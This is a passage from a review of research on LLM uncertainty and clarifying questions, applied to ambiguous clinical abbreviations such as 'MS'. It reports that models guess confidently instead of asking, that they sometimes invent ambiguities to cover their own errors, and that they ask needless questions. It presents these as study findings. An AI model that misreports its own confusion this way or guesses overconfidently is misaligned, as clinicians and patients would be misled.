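| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the signals pointed the wrong way, so that higher confidence went with larger errors.

Wikipedia counts give only a rough estimate of true probabilities, although two other text collections gave similar figures. The models were also small, and larger ones might make fewer errors, but the argument about probabilities applies to models of any size.

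Tomov and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguity that a clarifying question would remove, so applying their results to shorthand goes beyond what they tested. The problem they found may also do less harm here. An assistant whose samples split evenly between two readings shouldn't guess, whatever caused the split, so semantic entropy is still a useful warning. But it can't show whether to ask the doctor or consult a dictionary, and it gives no warning if the model has learned only one reading.

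### Testing clarified versions of the request

One way to find out why a model is uncertain is to change the input and see whether the uncertainty changes. A clearer request removes uncertainty caused by ambiguous input, but not uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge or by randomness in how it picks words. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* counts this randomness as a third cause.

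Hou and colleagues use this in a method called input clarification ensembling, or ICE. It has three steps:

1. A model writes several clarified versions of the request, each of which settles the ambiguity in a different way.
2. The model answers each version several times.
3. The method compares the answers between versions and within each version.

If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the request was ambiguous. If they still vary within a version, the model probably lacks knowledge. In symbols, where *Y* is the answer, *X* the request and *C* the clarification:

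H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + average H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

The first term on the right measures disagreement between the versions and the second measures what remains after clarification.

In the versions of the night nurse's instruction, "MS" might stand for mental status, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. If each version always produces its own set of checks and the three are equally likely, the total uncertainty is about 1.6 bits, all from the first term. "Metacarpophalangeal" is already spelled out and needs no clarification, so the split between fingers and toes stays in the second term. The assistant could then ask about "MS" and look up the joint.

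Hou and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and measuring how its answers changed. The scores for ambiguous and clear questions were nearly the same. Their own method assumes that the wording of the request is the only source of ambiguity, and they concede that the second term is not quite the usual measure of missing knowledge. The method also depends on which versions of the request the model writes. If the model never writes a version in which "FSH" is a hospital, the method will score "FSH" as clear.

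### CircleClar

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only those that a particular model has learned and can give. One example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has only one answer to give, even though the question is still ambiguous.

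Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model can give. It works through the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, so it can test commercial models too:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer would be the only right one. The rewrite must not contain the answer itself.
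3. Put the rewritten question to the model ten times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most common reply and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

The assistant abstains if no candidate readings remain, answers if there is one, and asks if there are two or more.

Merging by meaning suits shorthand, because it can ignore differences that don't affect the task, such as the two readings of "refer to PT".

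#### The cycle on "MS"

Suppose the question is "What does MS stand for in 'MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h'?" and the model proposes five candidates. The replies in this table are invented.

| Candidate | What the rewritten question adds | Replies that match | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status | The doctor is recording how awake and oriented the patient is | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Morphine sulfate | The patient is receiving an opioid for pain | 9 of 10 | Yes |
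| Magnesium sulfate | The patient has pre-eclampsia and is receiving a drug to prevent seizures | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Multiple sclerosis | The patient has a disease that damages the covering of the nerves | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Medical student | A trainee is on the ward | 3 of 10 | No |

Four readings remain, so the assistant is right to ask. But the test has also kept multiple sclerosis, which the four-hour recheck makes unlikely. The cycle checks whether the model can get back to a reading after a hint, not how well the reading fits the original sentence. With "MS 2 g", the hint about an opioid might bring back "morphine sulfate" every time, although the dose rules it out, and the assistant would ask a needless question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that CircleClar treats all surviving answers as equal and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The rule for when to ask needs those probabilities.

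The cycle also takes many calls to the model. With five candidates, it needs six calls for the lists, five for the rewrites and fifty for the replies, 61 in all, plus the calls that group answers by meaning. A hospital would probably run it only on a preset list of terms, not every time "BP" appears.

#### How well it worked

The researchers tested CircleClar on four models (two versions of Qwen3, GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.5). They used 1,000 ambiguous general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, 100 questions whose answers they had checked and corrected by hand (AmbigQA-HQ), and 96 ambiguous database requests from Ambrosia. CircleClar had the best F1 score for recovering a model's answers in seven of the twelve combinations of model and test set.

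On the hand-checked questions, the two GPT models gave different results:

| Method | F1, GPT-5.4-mini | F1, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| Asking once for all plausible answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Collecting 50 separate answers | 55.5 | 61.8 |

With GPT-5.5, CircleClar did barely better than simply asking for a list, and worse than ICE, the older method. CircleClar recovered 68% of the answers GPT-5.5 could give, while ICE recovered 85%. Part of ICE's lead may come from its cut-off, which the researchers tuned for each model and test set to get the best score. But the result also fits a pattern in the tests. Checking candidates removes many false ones from small models, while larger models propose fewer false ones, so the main problem becomes the answers they leave out.

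CircleClar was the best method overall at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model, and its lead was clearest on the hand-checked questions. Most older methods were close to chance at detecting ambiguity. CircleClar also did best in most tests of choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Giving the models the same three-way rule in a prompt, without first working out the set of answers, brought little consistent improvement.

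The scoring may favour CircleClar over methods that work differently, because it uses a stricter form of CircleClar's own check. To decide which answers a model "really" had, the researchers gave it the test set's clarified questions and checked whether it replied correctly at least 90% of the time (80% for the database requests).

For shorthand, the bigger problem is that the test counts answering as the right choice when a question has two valid answers and the model has learned only one. A model that expanded "FSH" to the hormone in every note from Fairview Southdale Hospital would therefore get full marks. This scoring makes some sense for trivia, where a model can't give an answer it doesn't have. In a hospital, the assistant can ask about another reading without knowing anything about it, as long as it has some sign that one exists.

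CircleClar can't supply that warning, because it tests only the readings that the model proposes. Tang and colleagues note that a model may fail to propose a reading it would handle correctly if someone mentioned it. They also note that a model may return to the same false answer every time, which the cycle would count as knowledge. A hospital could make missed readings less likely by adding the readings in its own glossary to the candidates before running the cycle.

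### Finding the ambiguous words

A single uncertainty score for a whole note doesn't help much, because the assistant still has to work out which term to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* describes ShaQ, a method that divides the uncertainty among the words that cause it. One model marks the ambiguous phrases and writes three possible clarifications of each. Another answers the request under every combination of clarifications, and ShaQ calculates how much clarifying each phrase reduces the uncertainty.

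The order in which phrases are clarified can matter, because settling one may settle another. Suppose a note says "D/C MS", which could mean "discontinue morphine sulfate", "discontinue magnesium sulfate" or "discharge mental status", all equally likely. Learning what "MS" means removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty, because "D/C" then has only one sensible meaning. Learning what "D/C" means first removes, on average, 0.92 bits and leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about "MS".

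ShaQ averages over the possible orders. "MS" gets the average of 1.58 and 0.67, or 1.13 bits, and "D/C" gets that of 0.92 and 0, or 0.46 bits. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The assistant should ask about "MS", and the answer will settle both terms.

ShaQ writes clarifications for each phrase separately, so it could try senseless combinations such as "discharge morphine sulfate". As future work, the paper proposes a check to remove them.

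The researchers compared ShaQ with other methods on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs in which ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | AmbigQA, GPT-4 | AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| ICE | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.58 |

ShaQ's advantage on AmbiEnt is large, though the test had only 150 examples. Its advantage on AmbigQA is small, and it disappeared when GPT-5.4-mini gave and grouped the answers (0.64 for ShaQ and 0.65 for ICE). Even at 0.66, a clear question scores higher than an ambiguous one about a third of the time.

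The paper also applies ShaQ to MediTOD, a collection of 213 practice interviews in which medical professionals play both doctor and patient. ShaQ, running on GPT-4.1, processed each conversation one remark at a time, using only the conversation up to that point. In one interview, it flagged a patient's remark that their phlegm was "pretty dark" as unclear, since this could mean pus or blood. The doctor then asked whether there was any blood. ShaQ also flagged unclear remarks by doctors, such as a question about illness in "anybody in the home", which might or might not include visitors.

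These examples show that the method can pick out clinically important phrases. But they are selected cases, and the paper doesn't report how many ambiguous phrases ShaQ missed or how many clear ones it marked. The interviews are also spoken, and people use less shorthand in speech than in notes. If the first model didn't identify "FSH" as ambiguous, ShaQ would have nothing to measure.

### A threshold set on past cases

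A hospital may not need to correct a model's confidence estimates if it can learn from experience how far to trust them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help.

In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model gives a confidence of 0.44 to putting in the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal one, and 0.08 or less to each of two other actions. The system keeps only the options above a threshold, here 0.21. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. If only one option had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

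The threshold comes from past cases in which people have established the right answer. To apply the method to drug orders, a hospital could take these steps:

1. Collect 400 past orders, the number Ren and colleagues used, and have staff record the right reading of the shorthand in each.
2. Note how much confidence the model gives to the right reading in each order.
3. Sort these figures. To keep the right reading at least 95% of the time, use the 20th lowest as the threshold.
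4. For each new order, keep every reading at or above the threshold. Act if exactly one remains, and otherwise ask.

Suppose the threshold is 0.12. For the night nurse's instruction, the model gives mental status 0.50, morphine sulfate 0.28, magnesium sulfate 0.17 and multiple sclerosis 0.05. The first three readings are above the threshold, so they become the options in the question.

KnowNo guarantees that its list of possible readings includes the right one at least 95% of the time, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Poor calibration only makes the list longer and the questions more frequent. If people also answer the questions correctly, the system succeeds at least 95% of the time. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 15% less help than other methods to reach the same success rate.

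The 95% is an average over all the sets of past orders the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one set. Ren and colleagues therefore lower the threshold slightly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for that set.

#### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only if new orders resemble the old ones. If the hospital opens a maternity ward, "MS" will mean magnesium sulfate more often than it did in the 400 orders, and the old threshold may be wrong. A new note template or a group of doctors from another hospital could have the same effect. The answers must also be accurate, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a ward clerk guesses what someone else meant by "MS".

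Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to all orders taken together. If 90% of the shorthand is clear and the system keeps the right reading for 99% of it, it can reach 95% overall while keeping the right reading for only 59% of the ambiguous terms. The guarantee would not make an assistant ask about "FSH" if it is sure the term means the hormone, because such errors fit easily within the permitted 5%.

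To promise 99% for ambiguous drug names alone, the hospital would need at least 99 past cases. With exactly 99, the threshold would be the lowest confidence the model gave to the right reading in any of those cases, so one odd case could make the assistant ask about almost everything.

KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" to the model's choices, and if that option is correct, the person supplies the missing answer. This helps with local shorthand only if the model gives the extra option enough confidence to pass the threshold. Models seldom chose to abstain in MedQAbstain, so they might rarely choose the extra option here.

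Ren and colleagues also extend the method to plans with several steps, by using the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct choice in the plan. A hospital could treat a note with sixteen abbreviations the same way. The guarantee would then cover the whole note, but the threshold would fall, so the doctor would have to answer more questions.

### Overconfidence in medical answers

Models' stated confidence can be nearly useless in medicine. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, wrote 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without. The models rated their confidence in each of the 12,000 answers from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and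 its grades matched radiologists' grades on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

| Model | Inadequate answers overall | Inadequate answers with confidence of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The last column is not much lower than the one before it, so a reader who trusted only the confident answers would have seen almost as many poor ones. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124. The models also used very little of the scale. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84% of its answers, and Grok rated its confidence at 10 for 69%.

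About 88% of the most serious errors, those with clinically significant misinformation, came with a confidence of 8 or more. That share is approximate because the paper gives the total number of these errors as 131 in one place and 146 in another, but either total supports the same conclusion.

Extra context sometimes made the answers worse. One patient mentioned a "4th rib fx" (fractured rib) in her question, but the radiology report didn't confirm a fracture. Without the patient's details, Grok correctly answered that the fracture wasn't confirmed. When it also had her age, 87, and her insurance, it described how such a fracture heals. An assistant that looks up a patient's age to interpret an abbreviation could similarly pick a condition that is common at that age over the one in the note.

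The study tested models that are now old, and it measured only their stated confidence, not whether repeated samples agreed. The models correctly answered about 98% of questions about the meaning of a medical term, which are the closest in the study to expanding shorthand. The study is therefore better evidence on whether to trust a model's "9 out of 10" than on how often a model misreads a term.

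None of these studies measured calibration on clinical abbreviations such as "MS". The general-knowledge tests show that confidence signals are less reliable when a question has several valid answers, and the radiology study shows that stated confidence can be unreliable on medical text. A hospital would have to measure calibration on its own notes, scoring ambiguous terms separately from clear ones.

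A hospital may need more cases than it expects to check whether an assistant's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose staff check 100 readings of "MS" in which the assistant was 98% confident, and find two errors. The assistant looks perfectly calibrated, but the true error rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. With 20 errors in 1,000 readings, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. Most hospitals won't have 1,000 checked examples of each ambiguous term, so they would have to group terms. Grouping "MS" with "Levo" and "TAC", which can also be misread as the wrong drug, would hide less than grouping it with "BP".

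## Whether models ask, and what their questions cost and gain

Accurate confidence is useful only if the assistant acts on it. If an assistant sees a 50% chance that the shorthand means "mental status" and writes the night nurse's instruction anyway, the patient is no safer, however well calibrated the assistant is. Selective clarification therefore works only if models ask when they have reason to and their questions help.

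### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They randomly drew 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, where human annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. A question such as "Who played Annie?" counts as ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

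Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family first answered the questions, then judged in a separate task whether each question was ambiguous. They did both tasks with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 nano recorded whether each response from the first task contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models. The first three columns of figures are for questions without passages.

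| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Asked about, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
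| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

No model asked about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Without passages, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of them, and the lowest rate was 86%. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

The rates for clear questions, in the second column, weaken the claim that the models recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5 14B flagged both kinds almost equally often. If these models had asked whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would have asked about most of the clear ones too. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it sought clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more than its rate for ambiguous ones.

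The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But they also made most models less likely to ask, and with them GPT-4o recognised only 62% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that models take supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. An assistant that opens a patient's chart to interpret "MS" could likewise stop doubting the term even though nothing in the chart settles its meaning.

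These rates may understate how often current assistants ask. The first task called for a direct answer, which could have discouraged questions, and the newest model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. But slightly newer models behaved similarly. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3. They asked or declined to answer on only about 3% of AmbigQA questions unless a prompt offered those options. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, on ambiguous programming tasks, but it prompts them to write code or ask one question, so it can't show whether they would ask unprompted.

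Some assistants may be starting to ask questions before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of this.

### Why models learn to guess

Benchmarks usually reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give credit only for a correct response. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains false statements.

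On such a test, a model that gives a 50% chance that "MS" means "mental status" scores half a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it asks. This fits Matheson and colleagues' explanation of why models rarely decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target, *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

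*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the 50% guess about "MS" would have an expected score of −4 and the model should not answer. The target works like the confidence threshold in the expected-loss rule.

This would stop rewarding reckless guesses, but it would not reward a good question. Asking the doctor what "MS" means would score zero, the same as "I don't know", even though her reply would resolve the ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues also exclude this kind of ambiguity from their formal definition of an error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their proof therefore explains unjustified guessing about facts better than it explains failure to ask what a user meant.

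Human ratings may have a similar effect. Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences between replies, and the raters usually see only the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that a complete answer then looks better than a question, even if the answer assumes the wrong meaning. This idea led them to a different way of scoring replies.

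### Scoring a question by the conversation it leads to

Zhang and colleagues' method judges a clarifying question by whether it eventually gets users the answer they wanted:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, reply to each question.
3. The model uses each reply to give that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it happens to suit. If they tie, the direct answer wins.

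Suppose three doctors write "MS unchanged", and one means mental status, another morphine sulfate and the third magnesium sulfate. A good question can help all three, while a direct answer can suit only one. If all three meant mental status, a direct answer could score as well as the question, and the tie-break would then train the model not to ask.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring reply more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. It minimises this quantity for each pair:

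−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies since training began. β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. F1 scores compare the system's answers with the answers users wanted.

| Training | How often it asked | F1, clear questions | F1, ambiguous questions | F1, all questions |
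|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Never | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | Always | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus ratings of single replies | Always | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| The same, plus scores for the whole conversation | Always | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| A choice of asking or answering, scored by the whole conversation | 57% of the time | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

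Scoring the whole conversation produced clearly better questions. Scoring single replies brought no overall improvement for this model and had mixed effects on the other two the researchers tested, which fits their explanation of why assistants seldom ask.

The method was much less successful at teaching a model when to ask. With Llama 2, the version that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched the human labels of "ambiguous" and "clear" in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% when the same number of clarifying questions was assigned at random. Its F1 score was less than one point higher than with random assignment. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4%.

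The simulated users may also have been unusually helpful, because each one had the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints, which might explain why questions helped so much on clear requests. A doctor who wrote "MS" in her own note can answer questions about it as usefully as the simulated users did, but a patient reading someone else's note usually can't.

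### Teaching the choice between asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on the choice between asking and answering. They started with example conversations in which one of the two was the right next step. For each conversation, a large model wrote a reply that took the wrong step, and they then used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer the right reply.

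The smaller model also writes its own replies during training. If it answers when it should have asked, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected example. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then becomes a preferred or a rejected example, depending on whether that answer is good enough.

In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table listed $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. A model that had only imitated example conversations answered "$909". The model trained with Chen and colleagues' method asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and gave the right figure.

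With only 50 training conversations about financial tables, the method raised the score for choosing between asking and answering from 69.0 to 82.2. This score, macro F1, gives the two choices equal weight. The F1 score for answers given after a question rose from 43.5 to 57.2. When the researchers assigned the preferred and rejected steps at random, the score for choosing fell to 63.2, so the gain depended largely on the contrast between asking and answering.

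The results were weaker for questions about short passages. With 50 conversations, the model made the right choice 84.7% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 52.3. Few of these questions needed clarification, so a model could reach high accuracy by nearly always answering. On a third task, turning requests into database queries, a model trained only to imitate 250 conversations already reached 99.8% accuracy. The researchers had created the ambiguous requests by systematically altering clear ones, which may have left a pattern that was easy to learn.

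A hospital could build similar pairs from its own notes. For "MS 2 g" in an order, the preferred reply would expand the term to magnesium sulfate and the rejected one would ask what it means. For "MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h", the preferred reply would ask and the rejected one would expand the term. The labels would have to be accurate, because Chen and colleagues warn that noisy labels can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

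### Showing a model its own answers

Baan and colleagues tried belief-augmented generation, a method that needs no training. The model answers a question ten times, then receives all ten answers in a second prompt. It should reply directly if the answers are consistent, ask a clarifying question if they reflect different interpretations, and decline if they state contradictory facts. After a clarifying question, the model can repeat the process before giving its final reply.

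The researchers tested this on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. They also tested a prompt that offered the same three choices without showing the ten answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it did not decline. The last column uses the best of three prompts.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Three choices offered | Three choices and ten answers shown |
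|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from excluding the questions the models declined to answer, which accounts for most of the gain for the Qwen models. For Gemini, the strongest model, the instruction alone produced most of the gain. This suggests that a hospital should try a clear instruction before paying for ten extra answers, although a similar instruction produced little consistent improvement in the CircleClar tests.

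The ten answers were a good guide to when a direct reply was unsafe. Across the three prompts, Qwen3 14B's ordinary answers had been right for 68.5% of the questions it answered directly, 16.5% of those it asked about and 12.2% of those it declined.

A model's ten answers to a question were a poor guide to whether the user could help. About 61% of the questions Qwen3 14B asked the user about were ambiguous, barely more than the 58.5% in the whole test. Gemini did worse when it had its ten answers, with 64% of the questions it asked about being ambiguous, compared with 77% when it had only the instruction.

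Models sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their own mistakes. If their sampled answers named several actors for one film role, for example, they might ask which of several adaptations the user meant, when no such adaptations existed. A model that confuses "metacarpophalangeal" with the similar word for a toe joint might likewise ask the doctor whether the joint is in the hand or the foot, although the term refers only to the hand.

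Baan and colleagues argue that even a question like this may be better than giving a wrong answer, though it could confuse the user. In a hospital, the assistant could check a medical dictionary before interrupting the doctor.

### Asking when the facts already suffice

An assistant can also ask for information that would make no difference. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify when the available facts settle a medical decision. They used 15 clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's characteristics and compare the total with a threshold.

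One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add 1 point, and a previous stroke adds 2. A total of at least 2 means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so they are at high risk whatever else the record contains. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes could score anything from 1 to 4 if the record omits their age and stroke history. The second record contains more of the relevant facts, but it doesn't show whether the patient is at high risk.

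In each test question, a model was given one settled case and one unsettled case and had to identify which had enough information. The researchers started with 120 pairs of cases and expanded the set to 1,080 by adding a relevant fact or irrelevant text to one case in a pair without changing the right answer. The table shows error rates for two models with reasoning off and at the highest reasoning setting tested. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

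| Change to the pair | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, highest | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 1.7% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Relevant fact added to the unsettled case | 52.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| Short irrelevant text added to the settled case | 47.5% | 2.5% | 55.8% | 14.2% |

Reasoning helped greatly. Without it, adding a few irrelevant words made the models more likely to treat a settled case as unsettled, which in practice could lead to a needless question. Adding a relevant fact made them more likely to treat an unsettled case as settled. Most models still showed this second effect with reasoning, but GPT-5.5 made too few errors at its highest setting to confirm or rule it out.

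The same distinction applies to shorthand. "MS 2 g" is clear despite being short, but "MS unchanged" can remain ambiguous even in a long chart. The assistant should consider whether any missing fact could change its reading, rather than how much of the chart it has seen.

The study is only indirect evidence about over-asking, because the models had to choose between two artificial cases and could not ask questions. Watanabe and colleagues cite HealthBench, a test of health conversations, as a benchmark that evaluates requests for more information, but say that few researchers have studied whether models stop asking once they have enough.

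### What questions do to the people who answer them

Questions can make people check the result less carefully. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's help. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, such as an installation deadline.

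People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about than in other parts.

A doctor who has just told the assistant that "MS" means magnesium sulfate might likewise overlook a wrong dose in the order it drafts. The expected-loss rule should include this risk in the expected loss from asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of drafted orders contain a wrong dose and each uncaught error does 1,000 units of harm. If answering a question lowers the doctor's chance of noticing the error from 60% to 50%, and nobody else checks the order, the question adds 1 unit of expected harm. If the expected loss from asking was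 previously 2 units, it is now 3. The assistant can reduce this risk by showing the doctor the finished order after they reply and asking them to confirm both the drug and the dose.

The effect may be smaller for doctors than for this study's participants, who were online volunteers making imaginary choices. The recommendations also took account of participants' answers, so some may have checked less because the result suited them better. But people seem to miss many errors anyway. In a pilot with 21 participants, only six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed a factual error.

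Irrelevant questions seem to annoy people more than long ones. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the one whose questions seemed more burdensome. A measure of how little value the questions added predicted their choices 71.1% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted them 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. However, the conversations in each pair were of similar length, and the annotators read finished transcripts, so the study didn't measure how tired or delayed a real user would be.

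Patients may tolerate more questions than busy professionals would. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 people as they used Google prototypes to discuss their own health questions. In the first round, one version asked four to ten questions before answering, and participants valued these questions despite the delay.

In a later experiment, 130 people used both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the version that asked as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. Its layout may have contributed, because it kept the best answer so far in a separate column while the conversation continued. An assistant asking about shorthand could likewise give the patient a provisional explanation beside its question.

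None of this shows how many people would abandon a task if an assistant kept asking questions. Participants who have agreed to complete a study are less likely to leave than a doctor between patients, and people worried about their own health have a strong reason to continue. A hospital could measure the burden on staff directly by recording how long they take to answer each question, how often they ignore questions, and how often they close the assistant without finishing.

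### Questions that a patient can answer

Patients may be willing to answer but unable to supply the information the assistant needs. Sayres and colleagues cite experiments in which models assessed written medical scenarios accurately but did less than half as well when laypeople acted out the same scenarios in conversation. The laypeople did no better with a model than without one, largely because they struggled to provide the necessary details.

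A patient who asks about an abbreviation in a hospital letter can't say what the writer meant, so the assistant should ask about something she can see in the letter. Sayres and colleagues also note that laypeople find it harder to answer two questions at once, so the assistant should ask one question at a time.

Suppose she writes, "My hospital letter says MS. What does that mean?" A poor question would be:

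"Does MS mean multiple sclerosis, mental status, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate in your letter?"

The same options would work well for the doctor who wrote the note. The patient can only guess, and she may choose multiple sclerosis because it is the only one she has heard of. The question could also frighten her by suggesting she has the disease.

A better question would be:

"MS has several meanings in medical letters. Could you copy out the whole line it appears in, with any heading above it?"

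She needs no medical knowledge to do this, and her reply may be enough to settle the meaning:

| What she copies | What the assistant can tell her |
|---|---|
| "Medicines given: MS 10 mg for pain" | MS almost certainly means morphine sulfate, a strong painkiller |
| "Medicines given: MS 4 g, pre-eclampsia" | MS almost certainly means magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures |
| "Examination: MS alert and oriented" | MS means mental status, and the letter describes her as awake and aware of her surroundings |
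| "Review: MS stable" | The line doesn't settle the meaning, so the assistant should ask which department sent the letter |

If the last letter came from a neurology clinic, multiple sclerosis becomes more likely, but mental status is still possible. The assistant could then ask whether the letter lists her diagnoses. If it doesn't, the assistant should explain that the abbreviation alone doesn't show that she has multiple sclerosis, and suggest that she ask the clinic what the writer meant.
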